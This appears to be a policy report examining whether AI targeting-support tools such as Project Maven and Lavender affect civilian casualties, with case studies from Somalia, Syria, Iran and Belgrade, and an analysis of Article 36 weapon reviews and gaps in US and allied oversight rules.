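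The most direct test so far compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. It comes from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the British monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept. The investigation uses Manson's date for the arrival, December 2017, when Maven's AI reached Baledogle, an air base that housed American special forces. The main figures, as Bot Mutiny reports them, cover the two years on either side of that date, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

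| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average for the other 19.

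The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weak. With so few cases, chance alone could explain the rise from one in seven strikes (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

The death counts also depend on local reports of varying quality. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which starts in 2007, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents with at least fair evidence. The minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 in just four years, so that analysis probably includes some weaker reports. If monitors and local journalists followed the campaign more closely as it grew, documented deaths would have risen faster than actual deaths.

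The article does not include the Pentagon's response. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) has accepted few such claims, and the tally lists only five civilian deaths that US forces have confirmed. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document in which AFRICOM tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The document and remarks by a former special operations commander suggested that AFRICOM may have counted every man of military age as a combatant. A general described similarly loose targeting standards. AFRICOM told The Intercept (2019) that his summary was inaccurate but, citing operational security, would not say what the standards were.

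Other things changed around the time Maven was introduced. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Looser rules would probably raise both numbers in the formula, since they allow more strikes and riskier ones.

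Strikes had also begun to increase before the software came. The War Horse, citing Airwars data, reports 19 strikes in 2016. If both counts use the same definition, roughly 45 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017, so the pace had already more than doubled. Later years suggest that policy also matters a great deal. *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM's own count reached a record 63 strikes in 2019 and did not exceed that until 2025, when it rose to 124. Maven spread widely between 2019 and 2025, but Trump was president in both record years.

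It isn't clear how much anyone in Somalia used Maven at first. The first troops to receive it there disconnected it. Its early models could be less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, but they may have done better in Somalia because Maven's engineers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

The comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. As Shabibi points out, it doesn't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer either, although there could be a real improvement that was offset by the looser rules. We would expect more strikes with a tool that finds more targets faster, but also with looser rules.

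### The vehicle at Barisha

A single strike can sometimes show the software's contribution more clearly. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but according to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle.

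A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results, so the men's civilian status remains in dispute.

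Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road that the human observers had missed. In a test of object recognition, that would count as a success. But detecting a vehicle doesn't show who is inside, and someone had to judge that in the middle of a raid. If Manson's account is right, Maven probably had a large influence on the attack, since a commander can't call in helicopters on a vehicle nobody has seen. Still, someone might have spotted it a minute later, and the public account doesn't include whatever else the commander knew about it.

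The US military has admitted one civilian death from strikes it publicly linked to Maven. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of Central Command said that computer vision had helped identify the targets of recent strikes. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission doesn't show whether Maven had found the target near him or whether planners already knew about it.

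### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says between 170 and 264 students were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Iranian officials say the attack killed more than 175 children and teachers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children.

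An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the school strike in Iran. Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than two dozen senators demanded the findings in July, and that a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon had still released nothing by late November, so most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

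These accounts largely agree that old data caused the mistake. The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. By early 2016 it had a wall around it and its own entrances, and by 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The American target database still listed a military site there. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that Central Command officers created the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

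In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The database's automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times but never corrected the entry.

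The role of AI is much less certain. People familiar with the planning told the Post that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied precise coordinates. O'Connor cites media reports that attribute the strike partly to over-reliance on AI. But no public record shows that Maven proposed the school. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defense official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

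The sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame the people who compiled the target lists and missed the changes in the satellite images. A newsletter essay, *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, also describes old-fashioned human error as more likely and suggests that the building was already in a war plan. If so, Maven may have displayed or ranked the target without finding it.

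Maven could still have contributed to the mistake by speeding up planning. Three people familiar with the review process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets may not have been rechecked. The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for testing the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting. If software let planners prepare attacks faster than analysts could recheck the targets, the pace would have made the mistake more likely, even if Maven copied every entry correctly.

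According to Michigan Public (2026), Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, whose job was to catch such mistakes, by 90 percent. The teams had helped commanders confirm that targets were military and list places not to strike, including schools. Either full staffing or a slower campaign might have allowed the teams to spot the school, and one strike isn't enough to tell how much the cuts and the pace each contributed. Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the real fault lay in how the department chose its targets, whether or not it used AI.

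### Belgrade, 1999

A similar series of errors occurred long before Maven. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress that July. The CIA had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency as a target. An officer knew its street address but not its exact position, so he estimated the position from the addresses of other buildings, a method far too crude for aiming bombs. His coordinates were those of the embassy, a few hundred meters from the headquarters.

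Reviewers then checked the target against military and intelligence databases. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the databases had its new location, so the check did not identify the building as the embassy. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement agency and called colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

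In Belgrade, the planners had the wrong location for the building they wanted, while in Minab they apparently had the right location for a building whose use had changed. In both cases, outdated records made the target look acceptable, and one person's correct observation did not stop the attack. Bad data alone therefore doesn't indicate that AI was involved. The CIA was not overwhelmed by volume in 1999 either, since Tenet testified that this was the only target it had nominated by itself in the whole campaign. American forces have made other grave mistakes since. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes one of them, the 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 people.

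The Belgrade case doesn't rule out software as a cause of civilian harm, however, because old errors do more damage when a force strikes more targets. Suppose one in every 2,000 entries in a target database is now a civilian building and nobody rechecks the list. A force that strikes 100 entries a day will hit a civilian building about once every 20 days. At 1,000 a day, it will hit one about every two days. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which only copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error.

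### The case for reduced harm

Nobody appears to have published a measurement showing that an AI support tool reduced civilian casualties. The best evidence is indirect. Crootof cites researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. They also found that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, they succeeded more often, so an army may be able to harm fewer civilians without becoming less effective.

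These findings imply that a tool that prevented every misidentification would have halved the number of incidents in Afghanistan. But if the tool also doubled the number of strikes, the number of incidents would return to where it started. In Somalia, the number of strikes more than doubled.

The harm in Minab is an example of what software might prevent. The school was easy to find online, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. Albergotti reports that the military already had computer vision software that could detect changes between satellite images, and that reviewers could request it if they noticed something odd. It's unclear whether anyone did. Some targeting experts now want an automatic check of every target against public sources such as Google Maps.

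This is a stronger argument than the general promise of precision, because false alarms from such a check do little damage. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of 10,000 military sites, analysts would have 200 extra files to read, about 50 hours of work at 15 minutes each. In a program that nominates targets, the same errors could put harmless places on a strike list. But a warning only helps if it reaches someone with the authority to remove the target, and in 2019 a correct warning about Minab didn't reach anyone with that authority. Lewis says militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

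### Records that could settle the question

Better evidence would start with a log recording, for every strike, whether AI first proposed the target or only ranked it, how old the intelligence was, how long people spent reviewing the target file and which rules applied. Investigators would then have to assess civilian harm the same way for every strike, with or without AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't begin this work.

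With such records, researchers could compare units that received a tool with units that were still waiting for it:

effect of the tool = change in harm per strike with the tool − change over the same months without it

If both groups fought under the same rules, a new presidential policy would affect both, and its effect would largely cancel out when they were compared. Maven's rapid spread in 2018 may have given the military a chance to make this comparison. The comparison would be misleading if commanders sent the software first to where they expected the heaviest fighting.

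The study would also need a much larger sample of strikes than Somalia provides. It would need nearly 700 strikes with the tool and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from one harmful strike in seven to one in five. The Iran war's 13,000 targets would be more than enough if the records show which targets Maven proposed and which came from older lists.

Casualty counts don't include attacks that the software helped prevent. If Maven had flagged the school and an officer had removed it from the target list, Airwars would have had no incident to count. The log should therefore include the targets that planners dropped and why they dropped them.

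A few documents would answer most of the questions about Minab by showing when the building entered the target list, what Maven did with the entry, who approved it and whether anyone requested the optional vetting.

Public information on civilian harm has become scarcer. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm. The command had announced 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by December 3.

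## Does international law require a review of support tools?

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check new equipment for legal problems before it reaches the battlefield. Several legal scholars conclude that this duty covers software that helps choose targets. It probably doesn't cover most maintenance software. Whether it covers tools in between depends on how a state defines the equipment that needs review and how it expects to use the tool.

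### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 applies to each "High Contracting Party", meaning each state that has joined the protocol. More than 170 states have joined, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), but Israel and the United States have not. Those two states are legally required to review new weapons only if some other rule requires it.

That rule could come from customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Article 36 arguably reflects such a rule. The protocol's wide membership supports this view, but few states are known to conduct reviews. Buchan quotes a 2019 article, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, which put the number at fewer than 20. Even if all of them belonged to the protocol,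 that would be fewer than one member in eight. States often keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. Israel calls reviews the best way to make sure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but doesn't say that it has to conduct them.

Buchan finds a firmer basis for a duty to review in the Geneva Conventions themselves, which oblige states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan argues that a state can't meet this obligation without checking new equipment before its forces use it. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it requires a check only before use and only against the law of war.

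Article 36 applies from the "study" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare through its "development, acquisition or adoption". An early study needs only a light review, but the state has to look more closely as the project advances. A state that buys equipment must do its own review and can't rely on the supplier's assurances or another country's findings. Buchan adds that when a state develops software for its police, the duty begins once the state decides that the software would be useful in war. The same reasoning should apply to software that an army first bought for its offices.

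Reviewers have to check the equipment against the protocol and "any other rule of international law" that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. A tool that tracks everyone's phones could therefore raise questions about privacy as well as attacks.

The last important phrase is "in some or all circumstances". Few things are unlawful in every circumstance, so a review often ends in conditions on use instead of a ban. Reviewers consider a tool's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Buchan gives the example of Where's Daddy?, the Israeli tool that alerts officers when a marked person arrives home. Reviewers should warn commanders that attacks on homes could cause excessive civilian harm, and that they need to estimate that harm carefully before each attack. Reviewers should also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using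 a less destructive munition.

### Weapons, means and methods

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the protocol defines none of these terms. Lawyers widely understand a weapon as an instrument that can carry out an attack, and the protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Support software is not a weapon in this sense, though it can be part of a weapon system.

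In a 2017 paper that Buchan quotes, the Netherlands and Switzerland count an item as part of a weapon system if it is an "integral element" of the weapon. If an army buys a targeting sensor as part of a missile system, for example, reviewers have to consider the sensor when they review the missile. Buchan similarly treats the software and interceptors of Iron Dome, Israel's air defense system, as one weapon system. Iron Dome detects incoming rockets, predicts where they will land and intercepts those that threaten populated areas, and nothing interrupts the chain from detection to interception. Most support software would fail this test, because a person stands between its output and the weapon.

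Lawyers often used to treat "means of warfare" as another name for weapons. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (McClelland, 2003) proposed a broader meaning that many lawyers have since adopted. McClelland, who reviewed land equipment for the British armed forces, included equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. A mine-clearing vehicle qualifies because it helps the force advance and attack.

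McClelland also applied this test to communications systems, and concluded that a system that analyzes target data and produces a "target solution or profile" needs a review because it is an integral part of the targeting decision. Systems that only show unit positions on a map or pass data on unchanged do not need one.

Buchan quotes a third test from Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Article 36 Reviews* (2017). A surveillance system needs a review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". This test is broader than McClelland's in one respect, because the information doesn't need to directly affect the force's ability to attack.

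Buchan uses both tests to conclude that Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? are means of warfare because they help people identify whom or what to attack, even though a person makes the final decision. Buchan doesn't consider software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate to be a means of warfare. Since Israel has not joined the protocol, this classification doesn't by itself show that Israel had to review the three tools.

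The case for including Lavender and Gospel is strong, but excluding terrain maps and navigation aids is harder to justify. A terrain map can show which hillside hides a gun, and planners may use it to choose where to aim. A navigation aid that guides a bomber to its target seems at least as close to the attack as a mine-clearing vehicle. Buchan offers no separate argument for excluding maps or navigation aids.

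Some states use broader rules. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collects the procedures of nine countries. Germany's definition of means of warfare covers objects that directly influence offensive or defensive capabilities, so it could include software that warns of an attack. Norway requires a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning, which should cover a strike-planning aid whether or not it counts as a means of warfare.

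A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons or means, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones. It doesn't include the tactics that troops choose in a particular operation. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applies this term to support software. According to Buchan, her argument implies that decision support systems can be means of warfare, but she concludes that they are at least methods.

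Reviewing the use of the software as a method of warfare avoids a dispute about what the software is. Israel's military describes Lavender as a database, and a state could argue that a database is not a means of warfare. But if an army regularly selects people to attack from a ranked list, that practice is easier to call a method. This approach may still lead to few reviews. The Dutch review commission, established in 1978, had examined only one method of warfare by 2017.

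In a separate essay on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, Klonowska calls for reviews of all "technologies of warfare" that meet certain criteria. Reviewers would first consider whether the item or its expected use could be unlawful. They would then ask whether it is integral to critical military decisions, turns raw information into something officers can act on, and is intended by the military for use in hostilities.

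According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC considers decision support software a means of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform and a method of warfare if it influences how forces use weapons. They add that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically.

### Five tools, three tests

The table applies the three tests to five kinds of support tool, assuming that a person decides on each attack. The entries are inferences, because the sources for the tests do not apply them to all five kinds.

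| Tool | Integral element of a weapon (Netherlands and Switzerland) | Direct impact on offensive capability (McClelland) | Information used in targeting (Boulanin and Verbruggen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance forecast | No | Probably not | Only if planners use it to assign aircraft to targets |
| Munitions scheduler | No | Arguable | Yes, if it matches bombs to targets |
| Translation tool | No | Unclear | Yes, if analysts use the translations to find targets |
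| Video-labelling model | Only if it is built into a weapon | Yes, if it produces target profiles | Yes, if analysts use the labels to find targets |
| Strike-planning aid | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The munitions scheduler is hard to classify because supplies can limit the number of attacks, as at the air base in the earlier example. It can therefore have a large effect on offensive capability, but so can a shortage of fuel trucks. If every such item needed a review, military lawyers would have to examine trucks and spare parts. McClelland's word "direct" excludes these items, but it doesn't specify how many steps may separate the equipment from the attack. A scheduler that proposes a particular bomb for a particular target, as Fire Factory reportedly does, is closer to requiring a review than one that only counts the stock.

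The translation tool shows a different weakness in McClelland's test, which exempts systems that pass data on without altering its content. A translator is supposed to preserve content, but a mistranslation changes it, as happened with the Arabic word for "payment" in the Israeli case described earlier. A reviewer who considered only the tool's purpose would therefore exempt it, though its likely errors might justify a review. Boulanin and Verbruggen's test covers the tool once analysts put its translations into target files. Klonowska's criteria probably do too, since they include software that interprets or translates information before it reaches decision-makers.

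Most of the positive answers in the table depend on who uses the output. McClelland wrote in 2003 that reviewers need to understand a system's military use as well as the science behind it. But they have to judge that use before it happens. If an army buys a translation tool for equipment manuals, its lawyers can reasonably decide that Article 36 doesn't apply. They may never look at the tool again, even if an intelligence unit starts using it for intercepted calls a year later.

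### When an old tool becomes new

Article 36 applies only to "new" weapons, means and methods, but Buchan considers an existing one new if it undergoes a material change. Software that defends a military's own networks would therefore need another review if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into enemy networks, while a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not. McClelland likewise asks whether an upgrade affects what the weapon can do.

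National rules differ on whether a new use alone requires another review. Switzerland requires one if someone modifies a weapon in a way that alters its performance or intended use, so a new use without a modification does not seem to be enough. British guidance from 2016, which Buchan quotes, calls for further review after "any change in a systems' use or capability". That wording would cover unchanged software that moves from a supply office to a targeting cell, if the software counts as a means of warfare in its new role.

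Assaad and Dorsey think a new use should be enough to call for a review. They cite Project Maven's move into targeting, which they call "intention creep". A system that lawyers approved for one purpose may need a new review when its function changes. For Maven, the Army's 2020 targeting tests would have been a clear time for one.

Small updates make it much harder to tell when software needs a new review. Suppose an army's lawyers review the first version of software that sorts intelligence reports, and the developers then release five updates. Decision influence here means how much more likely analysts are to nominate a person when the software shows that person first rather than last, given the same facts. The lawyers have decided that a rise of 20 percentage points is material. The figures are invented.

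| Version | What it does | Decision influence (points) | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts reports by district | 0 | | |
| 2 | Groups reports about the same person | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Puts the people with the most reports first | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | Gives more weight to reports that resemble those about known fighters | 40 | 15 | 40 |
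| 5 | Shows only the top 50 people | 55 | 15 | 55 |
| 6 | Sends the list to the targeting cell every morning | 70 | 15 | 70 |

By version 6, the sorting tool is nominating targets. No single update raises its influence by more than 15 points, so a lawyer who compares each version only with the previous one never finds a material change. If the lawyer instead compared each version with the one that passed the review, they would require a new review at version 3, before the software starts searching for people who resemble known fighters.

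Real changes don't come with such exact numbers, and no rule of law sets a threshold of 20 points. A strict lawyer might consider version 4 or version 6 material on its own. But the developers could truthfully describe version 4 as improving the search results and version 6 as saving an analyst an email. Lawyers who are told only this have little reason to examine either update.

Comparing each version with the last reviewed one works only if there was a review. The army's lawyers may have decided that a program for sorting reports by district was not a means of warfare. They would then have no approved version to compare with later ones, and would have to notice when the software first became a means of warfare.

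Function creep fits awkwardly with Article 36. The article covers study, development, acquisition and adoption, which a state normally does on purpose, whereas function creep is normally unintended. An army arguably adopts a targeting tool as soon as its officers start relying on support software to find targets. That reading would preserve the duty to review, but reviewers would still have to learn how the officers were using the software.

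### Review throughout a system's life

Some lawyers would review AI systems for as long as they are in use, instead of searching for a single decisive change. Assaad and Dorsey argue that one review before deployment is no longer enough, because machine learning models can change afterwards. They want engineers and lawyers to identify legal duties at the planning stage, design systems that people can question and audit, test them thoroughly and train their operators. Testing and legal checks would continue after deployment. Australia has adopted a similar approach for autonomous weapon systems, reviewing their legality from inception through their time in service.

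Buchan objects that Article 36 doesn't require this, because it applies to what is new, and an existing system becomes new only through a material change. The UK, Switzerland and Germany all link further reviews to some kind of change. The Strategist reports that the ICRC considers review an ongoing duty, but its example is also a modification that affects how forces use the weapon.

Continuous review could also overwhelm the reviewers. As of 2017, Sweden's review body handled about two or three weapons a year. A single tool updated weekly would have 52 versions a year, most of which might only fix bugs or move buttons. Lawyers who had to approve every version could easily start approving them without reading much, just as analysts might with a long list of targets.

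Buchan has the better reading of the word "new", but the practical difference between the two positions is smaller than it seems. Someone has to monitor a system to know whether it has changed materially. This matters especially for software that continues to learn after deployment, which Buchan acknowledges may behave in ways that nobody saw in testing. A state that follows Buchan's approach therefore still needs regular technical checks, even if its lawyers review the system only when those checks find a material change.

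### The commander's duties

The law already governs every attack, so it is fair to ask why a tool needs its own review. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. Assaad and Dorsey point out that these duties remain the same whatever technology a commander uses. ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* explains that the protocol also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders.

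Many of the relevant judgments also depend on facts that reviewers can't know in advance. In one of Buchan's examples, a soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into a wood is probably making an unlawful attack. If the soldier had intelligence that the enemy was about to attack from that wood, the same shots would probably be lawful. Someone reviewing the rifle beforehand couldn't know which situation would arise. The Netherlands therefore leaves decisions during an operation to commanders and their legal advisers, and told SIPRI that formal reviews of such decisions would be impractical. Assaad and Dorsey accept that Lavender and Gospel could pass a formal review, because they think the main problem is how the military uses these systems.

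These points show that a review can't replace a commander's judgment, but a commander can't replace the review either. The commander sees individual outputs, while the reliability of a tool becomes visible only across many cases whose correct answers are known. Suppose that 10 percent of the people on a tool's list are not fighters. A commander who could somehow verify 20 names would still find no mistakes about 12 percent of the time:

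0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

To measure an error rate of about 10 percent to within three percentage points, testers would need a sample of nearly 400 people. If each person took an hour to check, ten analysts would need about five working days. A headquarters may be able to spare the analysts for that long, but an officer who must decide on an attack that night cannot wait for the result.

Israeli intelligence staff reportedly tested Lavender during the war. A lawyer reviewing the tool beforehand could have insisted that the test measure whether people were lawful targets, not merely whether they were affiliated with Hamas. The lawyer could also have insisted that staff apply the result only to the cutoff they had tested.

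Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers could do this work in the field. They may lack technical knowledge, have no engineers to consult, and not know all the human rights rules that apply to a surveillance tool. A review at headquarters can bring together experts in both fields and pass their findings to commanders. In another of Buchan's examples, tests show that an armed autonomous vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately in worse conditions. Reviewers could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use the vehicle. They could also warn intelligence officers that a translation tool struggles with a certain dialect, and require an Arabic speaker to listen to the original call before anyone adds a name to a target list.

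Even a thorough review has limits, because an AI system may perform well in tests for reasons its developers can't explain. Buchan warns that the system's apparent compliance with the law could then be "more luck than judgement". A reviewer who isn't satisfied can restrict the system to predictable environments or refuse to approve it.

Reviewers also need to ask how often the software is wrong, and some may not. In 2017, Article 36 reviews in the Netherlands did not usually cover reliability because the purchasing process already did, although reviewers could consider reliability data if someone provided it. This makes some sense for ammunition, since the army has its own reasons to reject shells that don't explode. But a translation tool's error rate may be the most important legal fact about it, and a purchasing office that wants the tool for equipment manuals has no reason to measure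 how often it mistranslates a reference to a payment as a reference to a weapon.

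## What do national reviews miss, and what would close the gap?

The United States has not joined the protocol that contains Article 36, so only American law and policy require checks on its support tools. The main ones are a legal review of weapons, an approval process for autonomous weapons, and operational testing. Officials designed all three mainly for weapons, and software that ranks targets for a person to approve can be used without going through any of them.

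### Three American checks

Pentagon policy requires a legal review of "the acquisition of weapons or weapon systems", according to the department's Law of War Manual, which Buchan quotes. The armed services have traditionally defined a weapon by its intended effect, such as injuring people or damaging property. A program that ranks targets does neither by itself, so it can fall outside the American policy even if other countries' lawyers would call it a means or method of warfare.

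The word "acquisition" narrows the policy further. Users of the Maven Smart System can build functions on a platform the Pentagon already licenses, so a new targeting function may involve no purchase to prompt a legal review.

Weapons with some autonomy also come under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

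Some of these weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the undersecretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the undersecretary for research and engineering must approve development. The policy undersecretary, the vice chairman and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

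The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions that resemble decision support, such as cueing and prioritizing targets for an operator, but the directive covers these functions only when they belong to a weapon system. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version exempts even some autonomous weapons from the senior approval. These are supervised systems that protect unmanned vehicles, as long as they attack equipment and not people.

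In operational testing, troops try out equipment in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this testing for major programs. The Pentagon cut the director's office staff in 2025, and its latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Unless Congress rejects the request, the funding cut will come at a time when more of the military's equipment is software that changes every few weeks.

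### Where a support tool drops out

The truck function from the section on purchasing rules, which a targeting cell copied from a supply office, illustrates the gap. Suppose engineers then connect the copy to an armed drone that attacks the top-ranked truck without human approval. The entries in the table are inferences from the rules.

| Check | Ranks friendly trucks for repair | Ranks enemy trucks for a person to approve | Directs a drone that attacks by itself |
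|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of weapons | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Only if someone treats it as part of a weapon system | Yes, normally with senior approval |
| Testing | For predicting breakdowns | For choosing targets, if someone counts it as a new capability | Yes, as a weapon |

The version that directs the drone could need approval from four senior officials, while the version that advises a person might not need any. That difference makes sense if the person checks each truck. But if an officer approves the whole list in a few seconds, both versions will lead to attacks on nearly the same trucks, even though only one will have gone through a review.

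Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programs that connect decision support to fire-control systems, so that the software can cue a weapon automatically for its user. Making that connection takes visible engineering work, so it would be a natural time for a new review. But staff can email the truck function's list to the targeting cell without any such work.

### The 2026 update

The Pentagon may already have changed these rules. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered it to update Directive 3000.09, as Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth a week later. *Speed over Caution*, an online commentary, puts the deadline at 90 days, or early September. No new version appears to be public, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it.

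Senator Gallego was concerned that a rapid update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of using targeting recommendations from AI decision support systems, according to Vincent (2026) in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. A revision could bring these systems under the directive for the first time, but it could also loosen the rules for weapons and still leave the systems out.

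### Britain, Australia, Israel and the EU

Britain has two sets of rules that could apply to the truck function. Its 2016 guidance on weapon reviews calls for further review after any change in a system's use. A separate 2024 directive, Joint Service Publication 936, requires teams across the defence ministry to assess the ethical risks of their AI, including non-weapons software. The supply officer's function would therefore fall under the directive from the start, and its move to a targeting cell could also lead to a legal review if lawyers considered it a means of warfare. On paper this is better than the American system, but it still depends on someone reporting the move. There seems to be no public case in which the British rules led to a review of a tool like this.

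Australia reviews the legality of autonomous weapons throughout their time in service, which suits software that keeps changing. But software that produces a ranked list for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon. It would be reviewed in the same way only if Australian lawyers first decided that it was a means or method of warfare.

Israel praised weapon reviews in a 2016 statement but doesn't appear to have published one of Lavender, and it could argue that the tool needs no review because it is only a database. The reported wartime check of Lavender tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, not whether they were lawful targets, which suggests that a new review would be of little use if it tested for the wrong thing.

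A support tool can also fall outside civilian law. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells delivery firms and an army the same model for predicting breakdowns, the Act still covers the civilian sales. But it doesn't cover a version modified to rank enemy trucks and used only by the army, and a weapons review may not cover that version either.

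The EU AI Act excludes military software because member states remain responsible for their own national security and the law of war already governs attacks. But the law of war has no detailed rules on how to document and monitor software. The Act has no category for software that ranks people for attack, although it classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk.

### What Congress has proposed

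Congress has come closer to covering support tools in its fiscal year 2027 drafts of the defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed that the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies within a year of the act becoming law. The text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would extend these policies to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The covered uses include planning, target development, recommendations to attack and weaponeering (working out which weapon to use on a target and how).

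Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said the military had used AI decision support heavily to plan strikes in the Iran war. He argued that human planners in a group check one another because they have different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer.

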